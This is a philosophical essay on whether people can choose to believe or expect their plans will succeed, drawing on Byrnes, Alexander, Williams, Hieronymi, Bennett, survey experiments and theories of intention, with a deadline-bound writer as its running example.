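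In a follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander argues that predictions can stay accurate even when mistakes have no later consequences, such as being eaten by a lion one failed to see. His example is an investor who buys Bitcoin, plans to hold it until he retires, and checks the price every day. A green arrow pointing up makes him feel clever and rich, and a red arrow pointing down makes him feel stupid and poor. He never sells, so misreading the arrow would have no further consequence. (Alexander adds that the investor could die at 64, before he retires.) Seeing green has always felt better than seeing red, yet he doesn't begin to hallucinate green arrows.

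The natural explanation is that reward doesn't directly train vision, but Alexander says there may be others. Perhaps reward does train vision, but only in its broad principles, so that any change big enough to turn a red arrow green would also damage the investor's eyesight in other ways. This alternative matters for plans. If it is correct, desire can't distort beliefs that depend on machinery people need for everything else. An isolated forecast, such as whether Bitcoin will be worth more in twenty years, might have much less protection, because the investor could get it badly wrong and still cross the road safely.

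A commenter on the forum post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests a more specific way the third premise could fail. In some theories of planning, an agent starts with a picture of what it might do and what would follow, then shifts this picture towards the outcomes it wants. To do this properly, it must change only the probabilities of its own actions, not those of what would follow from each action. The commenter thinks that brains sometimes change the wrong probabilities, but presents this as a fairly loose hypothesis.

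The post's example is someone playing the computer game *Civilization* at ten in the evening who ought to go to bed. Suppose the player thinks that staying up would leave them with an 80% chance of being tired tomorrow and a 20% chance of being fine. If their brain gives ten times as much weight to the pleasant outcome, and wrongly applies this weight to the prediction, the two outcomes get weights of 0.8 and 2. The chance of being tired then seems to be 0.8 out of 2.8, or 29%. The player now expects to be fine partly because they want to be, without any new evidence about sleep.

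If brains do make this mistake, the third premise is too strong, because wanting can sometimes change a prediction directly. But the player doesn't decide to make the mistake and couldn't correct or repeat it at will. The conclusion only needs the weaker claim that deciding doesn't change predictions, so we should drop "wanting" from the premise, or at least allow exceptions to it. The argument then doesn't rule out wishful thinking about plans. Byrnes would presumably agree, since in his comment on the same post he calls motivated reasoning a natural and unavoidable failure of the way brains plan.

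### Choosing between a steady plan and a lottery ticket

There is also a functional argument for the limit, which doesn't depend on the details of the brain. An agent that plans has to compare its options, and the standard way to do this is to work out the expected value of each:

value of a plan = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome if the agent follows the plan × value of the outcome)

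Suppose an agent can follow a steady plan that pays $10,000 with probability 0.9, or hold a lottery ticket that pays $10 million with probability one in ten million. On average, the plan is worth $9,000 and the ticket $1. If the agent could choose its probabilities and liked to be confident, it would set both to 1. The plan would then seem worth $10,000 and the ticket $10 million, so the agent would take the ticket. It would almost certainly get nothing, and would make the same choice next time.

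Complete freedom would be even worse. The agent could also choose to expect $10 million from the steady plan, or from staying in bed. Every plan would then be worth as much as the best outcome the agent could think of, so all plans would tie. The agent would still want $10 million, but it would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. A different commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* makes a similar point about heating systems that choose actions by predicting their effects. Such a system can't predict that every action will produce the right temperature, because it would then be unable to tell good actions from bad ones.

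An agent that learns from reward therefore benefits from accurate beliefs, including unpleasant ones. Alexander quotes a commenter who points out that running away is better than standing still only if there is a lion, so it is useful to know whether there is one.

The functional argument is persuasive against an unlimited power to choose one's expectations, but much weaker against modest optimism, especially if the optimism is uniform. Suppose two plans would each pay $10,000, one with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.2. They are worth $3,000 and $2,000. An agent that doubled both probabilities would value them at $6,000 and $4,000, and would still pick the better one. It would go wrong only when it compared them with something whose value it hadn't inflated. If it were offered a certain $5,000 instead, for example, it would turn down the money and follow the first plan,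 losing $2,000 on average.

People can buy lottery tickets without expecting to win, so their purchases aren't a counterexample to this limit. They rarely resign from their jobs the day before the draw, as someone who really expected to win might. Some are probably paying for a few days of daydreaming. Others may overestimate their chances, but the error needn't be large. If the ticket in the example costs $2, a buyer who cares only about the average payout needs to think the chance of winning is one in five million instead of one in ten million. An error of that size is enough to lead someone to buy a ticket while still being almost certain that they will lose.

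### When the evidence is weak

If a plan is obviously going to fail, memory and general knowledge can rule out success about as firmly as the senses rule out scuba diving. Suppose that on the evening of 28 February the writer still has 40,000 words to write and has never written more than 3,000 in a day. She can't see the next morning, but she knows her own pace too well to expect to finish by then. Telling her editor that she will manage it, or sitting down to type, won't make her expect it.

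In early January the evidence is far weaker. Suppose a different writer, working on her first book and with no record of missed deadlines, starts the year 80% confident that she will finish by 1 March. She makes slow progress, and each week's progress is 1.5 times as probable if she is going to miss the deadline as if she is going to meet it. Her odds of finishing on time start at 4 to 1 in favour and fall to 4 ÷ 1.5ⁿ to 1 after *n* weeks.

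After three weeks, she should still think she has a 54% chance of finishing. For her chance to fall to 20%, her original odds have to shrink by a factor of 16, which takes about seven weeks from the start. By then it is 19 February, and she has ten days left. The evidence against scuba diving in the earlier example, at 1,000 to 1 for every second, would produce the same change in less than half a second.

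Weak evidence is also easier to distort. If the writer were a little generous to herself and counted each bad week as 1.2 to 1 in favour of failure instead of 1.5 to 1, she would need about fifteen weeks to get from 80% to 20%. After eight weeks, just before the deadline, she would still put her chance of finishing at 48%. A person at a desk with the same proportional bias towards believing they were scuba diving would count each second as 800 to 1 against it instead of 1,000 to 1. Starting from a million to one in favour of diving, they would need just over four seconds, rather than exactly four, to reach a million to one against. The bias would barely delay them, but it would leave the writer badly wrong about her book for the whole of February.

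The timing of the evidence also matters. A commenter in *Highlights From The Comments* contrasts lions with taxes: a person who is wrong about a lion will find out very soon, but a person can avoid thinking about their taxes for a long time. Alexander's Bitcoin investor is in both positions. His wish can't make him see today's red arrow as green, but it may well make him too hopeful about the price when he retires, because nothing he sees today will settle that.

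In an early version of his theory, Byrnes considered what would happen if desire strongly affected what people expect. Someone who received an unmarked gift box while hungry would expect food, and someone who received it in a noisy room would expect earplugs. People don't generally do this. He concluded that evidence and background knowledge usually favour one answer so clearly that desire has little effect, except to break the occasional tie between equally plausible answers. He has since changed his mind about some of the mechanism, and now thinks evidence comes closer to ruling out any expectation it contradicts, however strong the desire.

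Ties are common when someone judges a plan, though they may be rare when she looks at a desk. A first-time author has no record of her own. She might compare herself with all first-time authors, with authors who have already written half the book, or with her own habits at work, and estimate her chance of finishing at 30%, 45% or 60% respectively. None of these comparisons is obviously the right one. If she would like to finish, 60% may strike her as the most sensible figure. Her wish has then raised her expectation, and her world model hasn't prevented this because her evidence is compatible with 60%. Her evidence isn't compatible with 99%, so wanting to finish won't easily raise her expectation that high.

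So an agent that flatly disbelieves its plan will work can't simply choose to expect success, but the limit is looser when the agent is uncertain. Even then, desire mostly influences the expectation without giving the agent a choice about it. If the author decides to raise her estimate from 45% to 60% because confidence would be pleasant, she knows she has learned nothing about her book. She would do better to look for a reason to think that the third comparison is the right one, and she may well find one.

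## Is believing at will impossible in principle?

The explanation so far concerns human brains. If the limit comes only from how they happen to learn, perhaps some other creature could expect its plans to succeed whenever it liked. Cook, in *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, reads Hume as holding a view of this kind, on which beliefs just happen not to respond to the will, much as hiccoughs don't. Other philosophers think that no possible believer could believe at will. Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, compares the inability to believe at will with the inability to draw a square circle, which doesn't show a lack of artistic skill.

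William Alston defended the contingent claim in 1988, partly by reporting that he couldn't believe the United States was still a British colony, even for $500 million. He concluded that nobody can take on beliefs at will. Turri, Rose and Buckwalter explain the claim in *Choosing and Refusing* (2018) by comparing belief with digestion. The concept of digestion doesn't rule out a creature that digests its food at will, but people can't do this.

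Alston's example is a belief he has overwhelming evidence against, like the belief that one is scuba diving. The example is much less informative about a first-time author who can't tell whether her chance of finishing is 45% or 60%. An argument that believing at will is impossible for any believer would cover her case too.

### What would count as doing it

Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?* (1990), begins by setting aside some easy cases. In one, you tell him that he would never threaten anybody, and he replies that he will kick you on both shins unless you believe he is capable of it. You may well come to believe it, but only because his threat is evidence that he is. He also sets aside indirect methods such as hypnosis and brainwashing.

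The remaining question is whether someone could acquire a belief as directly as they can raise an arm when offered money to raise it. Bennett counts something as voluntary if a person can do it or not depending on their practical reasons, meaning reasons that bear on what it would be good to bring about rather than on what is true. By "believe" he means "regard as highly likely", so he is asking whether anyone can raise their estimate of a claim's probability at will, which is what the writer wants to do. Bennett suspects that when Descartes and Newman called assent free, they meant an act such as affirming a claim to oneself, which needn't change how likely one thinks it is.

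The line between direct and indirect control can be very thin. Bennett imagines wanting to spend an evening confident that tomorrow's weather will be good. He thinks of it, snaps his fingers in a certain way, and finds himself convinced. Nobody has such a technique, but Bennett sees no contradiction in the idea. It still wouldn't be believing at will, because he would have snapped his fingers to get the belief.

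### Williams's argument

In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that believing at will is impossible in principle. If nobody can blush at will, he thought, that is a contingent fact, because someone who could blush much as people hold their breath would be blushing at will. He thought belief was different because beliefs aim at truth.

According to *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1*, Williams meant three things by the claim that beliefs aim at truth: that we can assess beliefs as true or false, that to believe something is to believe that it is true, and that saying "I believe it's raining" is a qualified way of asserting that it's raining. The notes object that the first two points also apply to imagining and supposing, which don't aim at truth. The third seems to be a consequence of the aim and doesn't tell us what the aim is.

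Later philosophers have offered other interpretations, and *Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi, 2004) reviews some of them. David Velleman holds that beliefs aim at truth because the psychological systems that regulate them work to track it. This resembles Byrnes's account of a world model that prediction error corrects. Ralph Wedgwood holds that a belief is correct only if it is true. Hieronymi emphasises what a believer has to answer for. If you believe that the butler did it, people can ask what shows that he did, and can object if your other beliefs imply that he was in Paris. Someone who supposes this for the sake of argument doesn't owe them the same kind of answer.

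Williams's argument has a part about the moment before someone acquires a belief and a part about the moment after. The Harvard notes reconstruct the part about the moment before roughly as follows:

1. If a person can believe at will, then in some circumstances she can choose to believe some claim irrespective of whether it is true.
2. Whatever a person can choose to do, she can choose to do in full consciousness.
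3. So she can choose, in full consciousness, to believe the claim irrespective of whether it is true.
4. But nobody can do this, because she couldn't seriously think of what she was about to acquire as a belief, something that purports to represent reality.

Conclusion: nobody can believe at will.

The second step is open to doubt, since a baseball player can perhaps hit a pitch voluntarily without being fully conscious of what he is doing. A more serious problem is that "irrespective of whether it is true" is ambiguous. Suppose the writer chooses to believe, irrespective of the truth, that she will finish by 1 March. This might mean that she chooses an attitude that takes no account of the truth. Step 4 is then plausible, because such an attitude wouldn't be a belief, but step 1 isn't, because believing at will doesn't require her to choose such an attitude. Or it might mean that she chooses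 an ordinary belief without taking account of the truth, which makes step 1 plausible but not step 4. As Bennett says, a person can coherently think that he will get himself to believe something, that the belief will be false, and that he wants to be deluded.

Williams seems to have had more confidence in the part about the moment after. Barbara Winters reformulated it in 1979, and Buckareff (2014), in *Deciding to Believe Redux*, sets out her version. With light rewording, it goes:

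1. Anyone who acquires a belief at will does so in full consciousness and irrespective of its truth.
2. Afterwards, she can't in full consciousness regard it as her belief and also believe that she acquired it at will.
3. So she can't believe of any belief that she acquired it at will.
4. If she can never believe this, she can't know that she is able to acquire beliefs at will.
5. So she can't know that she is able to.
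6. But anyone who is able to acquire beliefs at will must know that they are.

Conclusion: nobody can acquire beliefs at will.

### Remembering where a belief came from

Winters rejects the second, fourth and sixth steps. She points out, against the second, that what first produced a belief may differ from what sustains it now. Suppose the writer made herself confident on Monday by deciding to be, and then wrote 3,000 words a day for two weeks. She could remember Monday's decision and still be confident, because she now has the finished pages as evidence.

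Winters accepts a weaker principle, that nobody can, in full consciousness, hold a belief while thinking that only their will sustains it. If this is right, a writer who willed herself to be confident would lose that confidence as soon as she saw that it had no other support. But the weaker principle doesn't rule out acquiring a belief at will.

Winters argues against the fourth step that people can learn about their abilities from others. The writer's friends might see her do it and tell her. Winters argues against the sixth that people can have an ability without knowing it. Buckareff has some doubts about this second reply, since it seems that nobody can intentionally exercise an ability they have never been aware of. He still accepts that Williams's argument fails, but points out that this doesn't show that believing at will is possible.

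Bennett answers the fourth step with an imaginary community called Credam, whose members can acquire beliefs at will. When a Credamite does this, he forgets that he has done it. He can only will himself to believe things for which he already thought there was some evidence, and he does so by willing himself to find them more probable. The Credamites have paid volunteers to acquire beliefs wildly at odds with everything else they believe, but the volunteers always fail because they would have to forget or rearrange too much. If someone later tells a Credamite what he did, he usually loses the belief and then remembers having willed it, though sometimes he refuses to believe what he is told. So each Credamite knows that he sometimes acquires beliefs at will, but he never knows that a belief he still holds was acquired that way.

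A Credamite author with mixed evidence could probably will her estimate of her plan's chance of success up from 45% to 60%, but she couldn't will herself to expect to write 40,000 words overnight. She could therefore change her beliefs on purpose, but only up to about the point where desire stops having much influence on what ordinary people believe.

Bennett also objects that Williams's argument would prove too much. If knowing that a belief didn't come from evidence made it impossible to hold, the same would be true of beliefs produced by hypnosis, which Williams allowed were possible. However, Williams thought such roundabout methods could succeed only through self-deception. Cook disagrees, and his counterexample involves no forgetting.

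Nick, a creationist, is an ambitious biology student at a small fundamentalist college. He thinks he has little chance of a career in biology unless he accepts evolution, and he doesn't want to spend his life pretending. So he decides to believe in evolution and goes to Harvard for graduate training. He expects that his teachers' prestige, social pressure, and the discomfort of constantly writing things he doesn't believe will eventually change his mind. Six years later he accepts evolution and remembers his scheme. It doesn't trouble him, because his standards of evidence have changed too. He now thinks he was wrong to believe that scripture settled such questions.

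Cook argues that the case doesn't depend on evolution being true, since an evolutionary biologist with strong enough motives could make himself a creationist in the same way. This seems right, though a graduate student in biology also meets a great deal of evidence for evolution, so Nick's scheme may explain less of his change of belief than Cook suggests. In any case, Nick didn't believe at will. His case shows that someone can knowingly plan a change of belief and keep the new belief afterwards, but the change took six years, which is too long for the writer, who has until 1 March.

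Williams's second argument was based on perception. We normally believe things about the world because they are true and our senses are working. He thought that a state people could produce at will would lack this regular connection with their surroundings, and so wouldn't be a belief. Bennett agrees that most beliefs must depend on the senses but sees no reason why all of them must. A Credamite who wills one belief a month still forms the rest in the ordinary way.

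Bennett rejects both arguments but thinks Williams's conclusion is true, and he tried to find a better reason for it. He suggested that a belief is a disposition, like fragility, and that nobody can change a disposition without changing something that underlies it. Perhaps, then, a person always has to do something else to acquire a belief. But five of his friends independently raised much the same objection. A person can raise an arm at will, even though she has to raise it in some completely specific way and doesn't choose every detail. Bennett accepted the objection and published the paper as an account of his failure.

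### Settling a question

Hieronymi thinks she can succeed where Bennett and Williams failed. In *Controlling Attitudes*, she begins by observing that a reason always bears on some question. Suppose that today is Friday and you have an exam on Wednesday. This bears on whether you will do well, because you have time to study. It also bears on whether it would be useful to believe that you will do well, because you would like to enjoy the weekend. If the first consideration convinces you, you already believe that you will do well, but if only the second does, you believe instead that confidence would be useful.

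According to Hieronymi, to believe something is to have settled the question of whether it is true. The writer may be completely convinced that confidence would help her sleep, which settles whether confidence would be useful. It may also lead her to intend to make herself confident. But it doesn't settle whether she will finish by 1 March. To believe at will that she will finish, she would have to settle that question for reasons that she herself thinks are irrelevant to it. Hieronymi argues that nobody can do this, because if she thought the reasons were relevant, she would be forming a belief in the ordinary way.

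This argument doesn't depend on what a believer can know or remember, so forgetting doesn't get around it. Hieronymi grants that the Credamites are possible, but says that they make themselves believe, without any intermediate steps, rather than believing at will. In *Believing at Will* she compares them to someone who could make soup just by deciding that there should be soup. Making soup would be much easier for that person than for a cook, but no more voluntary. In the same way, making oneself believe is still not believing at will, even when it is quick and easy.

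A person on the way to buy milk can justify both the trip and the purchase by saying why she wants milk. A Credamite who decides to believe that it will be sunny can justify his decision by saying that he wants a cheerful evening. But once he has the belief, people can ask why he thinks it will be sunny, and wanting a cheerful evening doesn't answer that question.

Hieronymi also argues that the limit applies to intentions. A government might see that intending to retaliate would deter an attack, but see no reason to retaliate if the attack came. It can't form the intention just because having it would be useful. It could give itself a reason to retaliate by rigging its own bombs to explode at home unless it launched them at the attacker, but then it would be manipulating itself.

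Hieronymi's explanation is more convincing than Williams's, but it doesn't solve the writer's practical problem. If the writer had a Credamite's power, she could become confident right away, and it would hardly matter to her that she had made herself believe instead of believing at will. Hieronymi's argument explains why being convinced that confidence is useful doesn't amount to being confident. To explain why people have no quick way of getting from one to the other, we still need an account of how their minds happen to work, such as Byrnes's.

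Neither Hieronymi nor Bennett denies that desire can affect belief. A threat might frighten someone so badly that they find themselves believing what they were told to believe. Hieronymi says this wouldn't be believing at will, because they wouldn't have done anything. Bennett similarly allows that wanting to believe something could immediately cause a person to believe it. He points out that we can wish for an arm to go up just because we want it to, without our raising it. Something can therefore happen because we want it to without our doing it voluntarily. This may be what happens to the *Civilization* player whose wish to keep playing makes them more optimistic about tomorrow.

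Buckareff defends a narrower conclusion, that nobody can consciously and directly acquire a belief for practical reasons alone. He argues that, from a person's own point of view, asking whether she believes something is the same as asking whether it is true. So once she notices that she has a belief, she will struggle to keep it unless she can find something she regards as evidence for it. A hunch may be enough. If the writer has a hunch that this book will go well, she can believe it on that basis, but only if she thinks her hunches are worth something as evidence. Wanting to finish may lead her to overrate them.

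### When the evidence leaves a choice

Most voluntarists claim only that we can believe some things at will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism*, almost all contemporary authors reject the view that every belief is voluntary. Opponents of voluntarism hold that no belief is voluntary, so one good example would be enough to refute them.

*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* distinguishes three strengths of the view:

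- "Insane" voluntarism holds that people can choose to believe any claim at any time.
- Pragmatic voluntarism holds that they can choose to believe something when they think that practical considerations decisively favour believing it.
- Tie-breaker voluntarism holds that they can choose when the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

Alston's example about the British colony refutes the insane version. If he is right that even $500 million wouldn't help, the example also counts against the pragmatic version, which Hieronymi argues against too. The tie-breaker version is the hardest to refute. According to the notes, William James combines it with the pragmatic version.

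Nickel (2010), in *Voluntary Belief on a Reasonable Basis*, gives the best case that believing at will is possible. Suppose you have lived for three years near some apparently unused railway tracks and have never heard a train. One morning you hear a whistle and feel the vibration of a locomotive. You could reasonably conclude that a train is nearby, since hardly anything else sounds like that, or reasonably withhold judgment, since there has never been a train before. In another of his examples, a birdwatcher sees what looks like an American goldfinch but has some reason to think that a similar species may have moved into the area.

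Nickel calls the evidence in such cases adequate but not conclusive. It would settle the matter if conditions were normal, but it is an open question whether they are. He argues that believing or withholding judgment is then voluntary, because both options are available, the person responds to reasons, and which option she takes can express her character, such as whether she is trustful or wary. He accepts that conclusive evidence compels belief and that a believer must think she has evidence. His birdwatcher's reason for believing that he has seen a goldfinch is not that it would be nice to have seen one.

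It isn't clear that these are choices. A wary person may find herself unconvinced by the whistle, just as a shy person finds herself blushing. Either response would be reasonable, but that doesn't show that she chooses between them. Nickel's examples also depend on treating belief as all or nothing. He thinks his view could be adapted to degrees of belief, but suppose the birdwatcher is 85% confident that the bird is a goldfinch. He may have some choice about whether to write "goldfinch" in his notebook and stop looking. It is much less obvious that he can choose between 85% and 95% confidence, which is the kind of choice the writer would need.

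Carl Ginet's examples raise a similar problem. As Nickel describes them, a person decides to believe something by counting on it, which means staking something on its being true and not preparing for the possibility that it is false. The writer could do this by declining to pay for a later slot at the printer, no longer drafting her apology, and treating 1 March as settled. Rosell (2009), in *A New Rejection of Doxastic Voluntarism*, argues that such people have accepted a claim without thereby believing it. Offering the writer a bet would help to show whether she believes she will finish on time or has only accepted it. If she would still rather bet on a coin toss than on her deadline, she has chosen how to act but still thinks she will probably be late.

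### Asking people who aren't philosophers

Much of the support for the stronger claim comes from intuition. Bennett calls the idea of voluntary belief "chokingly unswallowable" and says most people who think about it find it incoherent or absurd. Turri and colleagues tested whether ordinary people agree.

The first story was based on the testimony of Erskine Bowles, Bill Clinton's chief of staff, who told a grand jury that he couldn't stay in his job if he didn't believe the president, and so he believed him. In the experiment, 350 Americans each read one version of a story about Mrs. Platters, who works for a state governor. In one version, the governor announces that anyone who stays in his administration must believe that a certain bill will pass. Mrs. Platters wants to stay, so she chooses to believe it. In other versions, she has to know that the bill will pass, want it to pass, or be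 in one of seven other states of mind. Participants then rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Participants' agreement that Mrs. Platters could choose her state of mind averaged 5.58 for belief, the highest of the ten states, and 4.88 overall. But they were less sure that she now believed the bill would pass *because* she had chosen to. Average agreement with that statement was not reliably above the neutral midpoint of 4 for belief, but was 5.74 for intention.

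A second experiment, with 334 people, removed the threat to Mrs. Platters's job. She hears on the radio that people are more satisfied with life if they believe that humans will discover intelligent extraterrestrials within their lifetime, and she chooses to believe it. Agreement that she could choose rose to 6.0, against 5.27 overall, and agreement that she believed it because of her choice averaged 4.97, reliably above the midpoint. In later experiments, people were more inclined to say that someone could believe voluntarily if she was strong-willed, even when her evidence was poor. They also saw belief as more voluntary when the evidence called for inference than when it was perceptual, which fits the difference between a belief about meeting a deadline and a belief that there is a desk in front of you.

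Turri and colleagues conclude that voluntary belief is conceptually possible and, more tentatively, that people sometimes manage it. Their results count against Bennett's remark about what most people find absurd, at least if he meant people in general, but they are weaker evidence about what is possible. People can easily agree to something impossible if the contradiction takes a little work to find. For example, no village could have a barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves, because if he shaves himself then he doesn't, and if he doesn't then he does. Many people would probably still say that a village could have such a barber, and Hieronymi's contradiction is harder to find than this one.

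The participants may also have understood "choose to believe" loosely. They were quite willing to agree that Mrs. Platters could choose to *know* that the bill would pass. Turri and colleagues suggest that she already had everything else that knowledge requires and only needed to add the belief. Participants may instead have been thinking of her decision to go along with the governor. But the basic finding held in a later experiment that asked about "immediate" and "actual" belief, so loose wording may not explain everything. In *Are we pre-theoretically committed to doxastic voluntarism?*, Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt (2023) present new survey data and argue that ordinary talk of chosen beliefs is no obstacle to the view that belief is involuntary. They think the philosophical debate involves a refined concept of voluntary belief that survey respondents may not have.

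The stories about Mrs. Platters also asked people to judge someone else's beliefs rather than their own. Cusimano and Goodwin's *Folk Attributions of Control and Intentionality Over Mental States* reports four studies in which people credited others with at least moderate intentional control over a wide variety of mental states. Cusimano and Goodwin (2020) found that people attribute more voluntary control over beliefs to others than to themselves. PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* (2020) reports that participants judging other people were more likely to rely on general ideas, such as that anyone can choose to believe anything. Cusimano told the site that, on balance, he thinks people's feeling of having little control is closer to the truth, but that psychologists haven't fully settled the matter. If he is right, people judged Mrs. Platters from the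 less accurate point of view.

Other experiments suggest that ordinary people also separate Hieronymi's two questions. In *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo describe a study about a groom whose evidence suggested a 70% chance of divorce. Most participants said that he had an obligation to stay optimistic, and they even judged him more justified in believing that his chance of divorce was zero, but they still said that his evidence favoured divorce.

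Drawing on six experiments, Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues propose in *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning* that people see reasoning as a partly independent process that a person can use but can't override. Someone with this view could consistently say that Mrs. Platters can choose to believe the bill will pass, if they mean that she can look for reasons to think so.

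## Must an agent expect success in order to act?

Suppose the writer can't raise her expectation of success above 20%. If people could carry out only the plans they expected to work, she would have to deceive herself before she could start writing. Some philosophers think that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, and according to one theory of the brain, every movement starts from a false prediction. If either view makes confidence a condition of acting, an agent that doesn't expect its plan to work can't carry it out.

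"Expecting success" can refer to at least three beliefs. On Sunday evening the writer may be 95% sure that she will try to write on Monday. She is 20% sure that her efforts will produce a finished book by 1 March, and she may be 70% sure that delivering it on time would bring her what she wants, such as a contract for a second book. A man who buys an exercise bike may be certain that using it daily would make him fit but doubt that he will use it that often. A student may be certain that she will finish her degree but doubt that it will get her a job. A theory could require one of these beliefs for action without requiring the others.

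### Intentions as beliefs

Paul Grice defended a link between intention and belief in "Intention and Uncertainty" (1971). Ziska (2015) explains in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth* that, on this view, to intend something is to will it and to expect that one will do it as a result. The expectation rests on evidence. A person knows what she wills, knows from experience what she usually does when she wills such things, and has reason to think that nothing will get in the way. In the writer's experience, she misses 8 out of 10 deadlines that she wills to meet. So on Grice's view she doesn't strictly intend to finish by 1 March, however hard she works at it.

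David Velleman treats an intention as an expectation that tends to make itself true, which people form partly because they want to know what they are going to do. When someone decides to have an espresso, they accept that they will have one, and accepting this helps make it happen. They had no evidence beforehand, because the best evidence is the decision itself. Velleman concedes that this is a kind of wishful thinking, but according to Ziska he considers it a licensed kind, since these beliefs, unlike ordinary wishful ones, reliably come true.

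Velleman's licence is limited, because he also says that an agent isn't entitled to intend something unless he has reason to believe that he will do it if he intends to. The espresso example easily meets this condition, but the book example doesn't, because the writer has firmly intended to meet deadlines before and missed them.

Other philosophers dislike the idea of believing first and getting the evidence afterwards. Rae Langton complains that it makes intention "as bad as faith". Grice denied that an attitude counts as a belief if someone holds it because they would like it to be true. Sarah Paul keeps Grice's account of how people predict their own actions, but removes the prediction from the intention. In her view, an intention is a practical commitment, a settled objective that shapes a person's planning and gets them to act. The person can then infer what they will probably do from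 having this commitment and from whatever else they know. Paul's account fits the writer, who is committed to 1 March but gives herself a 20% chance because she knows how such commitments have gone.

### Ten carbon copies and a bookshop

Donald Davidson's best-known example against the link between intention and belief is a man trying to make ten carbon copies at once. He presses hard as he writes on the top sheet of a thick stack, but doubts that the marks are reaching the bottom. If all ten copies turn out legible, he has made them intentionally, even though he didn't believe he was succeeding.

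Someone who agrees with Grice could reply that the man intended only to press hard and hoped for ten copies. But the goal of ten copies explains how hard he presses, since he would have pressed less hard for three. If we say that he doesn't "intend" to make ten, we have to add that he is still carrying out a plan for making ten while doubting that it will work, which is all the writer needs to be able to do.

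In Michael Bratman's example, which Ziska quotes, the agent doubts that he will remember to try, whereas the carbon copier is certainly trying and doubts the result. Bratman intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, and would have no trouble stopping if he remembered, but he knows that he goes into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. When he thinks about it, he neither believes that he will stop nor believes that he won't, and he sees nothing irrational in this. Intentions normally support the expectation that people will carry them out, which is how people coordinate with each other, but a particular intention can exist without that expectation.

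The writer is in a more awkward position than the cyclist, who has no opinion either way, because she believes she will probably fail. Bratman himself thinks that people's intentions should be consistent with their beliefs. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) argues that even if a person can rationally intend something without believing that she will do it, she can't rationally intend it outright while believing that she probably won't.

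The writer can describe her intention in weaker terms. Richard Holton calls an intention partial when it is one of two or more alternative intentions a person has for achieving the same end. She wants her book printed this year, so she might aim to deliver by 1 March and also plan to pay for a later slot at the printer if she can't. Alternatively, she could agree with some philosophers that intending something requires only believing that it is possible. Even then, if she has 40,000 words to go on the evening of 28 February, she can't intend to finish by morning, though she can still intend to write as many as she can.

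Most of this disagreement is about which states of mind should be called "intentions". Whatever we call her state of mind, she can believe she will probably miss the deadline and still open the manuscript and start the next chapter.

### Resolving against the evidence

Marušić would answer that an agent who doesn't expect to succeed can start, but can't be serious about finishing. In his example, you decide to quit smoking. You throw away your cigarettes, tell your family you won't smoke any more and move your dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. But you have read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often 8 to 10, before they quit for good, and you have no reason to think you are different. If you believe you will succeed, you believe against your evidence, but if you tell your family, "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail," they may doubt that you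 have really decided.

He gives two reasons for thinking that a serious decision requires believing that one will carry it out. Someone who decides seriously will plan, speak and act as if she is going to do the thing, and these are ordinary signs of believing that she will. A decision is also meant to settle what one will do, and it hasn't settled this for someone who thinks she probably won't do it.

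Marušić argues that an agent needs more than Bratman's notion of acceptance, which allows treating success as given for the purposes of planning. Suppose you think your friend Caitlin probably can't come to dinner, but you cook for her and lay her a place just in case. You still couldn't sincerely promise your son that she will be there. Marušić also argues that a serious decision has to last, whereas people can accept something in one context and drop it in the next.

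Marušić's solution starts from an observation of Elizabeth Anscombe's. If you wonder whether you will go to the park this afternoon, you normally ask yourself whether you want to go and whether you have something better to do, rather than reasoning that today is Wednesday and you go every Wednesday. So you can answer a question about your own future actions either by predicting or by deciding. Marušić thinks that you should decide whenever the action is up to you. On his view, your reasons for doing it then also make it rational to believe that you will do it, and the statistics are still relevant but don't settle the matter.

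Marušić counts an action as up to a person if she could fail only by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking is up to the smoker in this sense, but getting into Yale Law School isn't up to an applicant, who may do her best and still lose to better candidates. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler tie intention to belief even more closely. They argue that an intention simply is a belief that someone holds on the basis of practical reasoning.

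This view conflicts with the argument that agents can't choose their expectations, and Marušić accepts that it involves some doxastic voluntarism. He adapts an example of Richard Feldman's, in which the head of a department offers a raise to everyone who believes, 30 seconds later, that their office lights are on. Feldman would run to the switch. In Marušić's version, people get the raise if they believe that the lights *will* be on in 30 minutes. Feldman can now acquire the belief without getting up, by deciding to turn the lights on later, so he seems to have chosen what to expect.

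Feldman does, in a way, choose what to believe when he decides to turn on a light, but Grice's account explains how without giving him any special power over his beliefs. Feldman knows that when he decides to turn on a light, he almost always does it, so his decision is excellent evidence that the light will be on. If he had forgotten to act on eight of ten earlier decisions, deciding once more wouldn't make him nearly so sure. The decision changes his expectation to the extent that he has learned to trust his decisions. In the same way, deciding to sit down on Monday can raise the writer's expectation that she will. But her expectation of delivering by 1 March already takes into account her decision to do so, so that decision can't raise it further.

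### Should a resolution change the odds?

Vavova (2018), in *From Outside of Ethics*, reviews Marušić's later book *Evidence and Agency* (2015), which defends the same view of resolutions and extends it to trusting other people's promises. She compares two runners. One has kept only 30% of her exercise resolutions and now resolves to run a marathon. The other is a superb athlete who always keeps hers, but places in the race are assigned by a lottery that only 30% of applicants win. Both runners have a 30% chance of running the marathon. Vavova agrees with Marušić that they should view that chance differently, because the first runner can affect hers by continuing to train.

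Marušić thinks that a person who treats whether she will keep a resolution as a matter for prediction fails to respect her agency. Vavova doubts this. Taking a flawed agency seriously seems to include looking closely at how likely one is to fail, since that is how one works out what to do about it.

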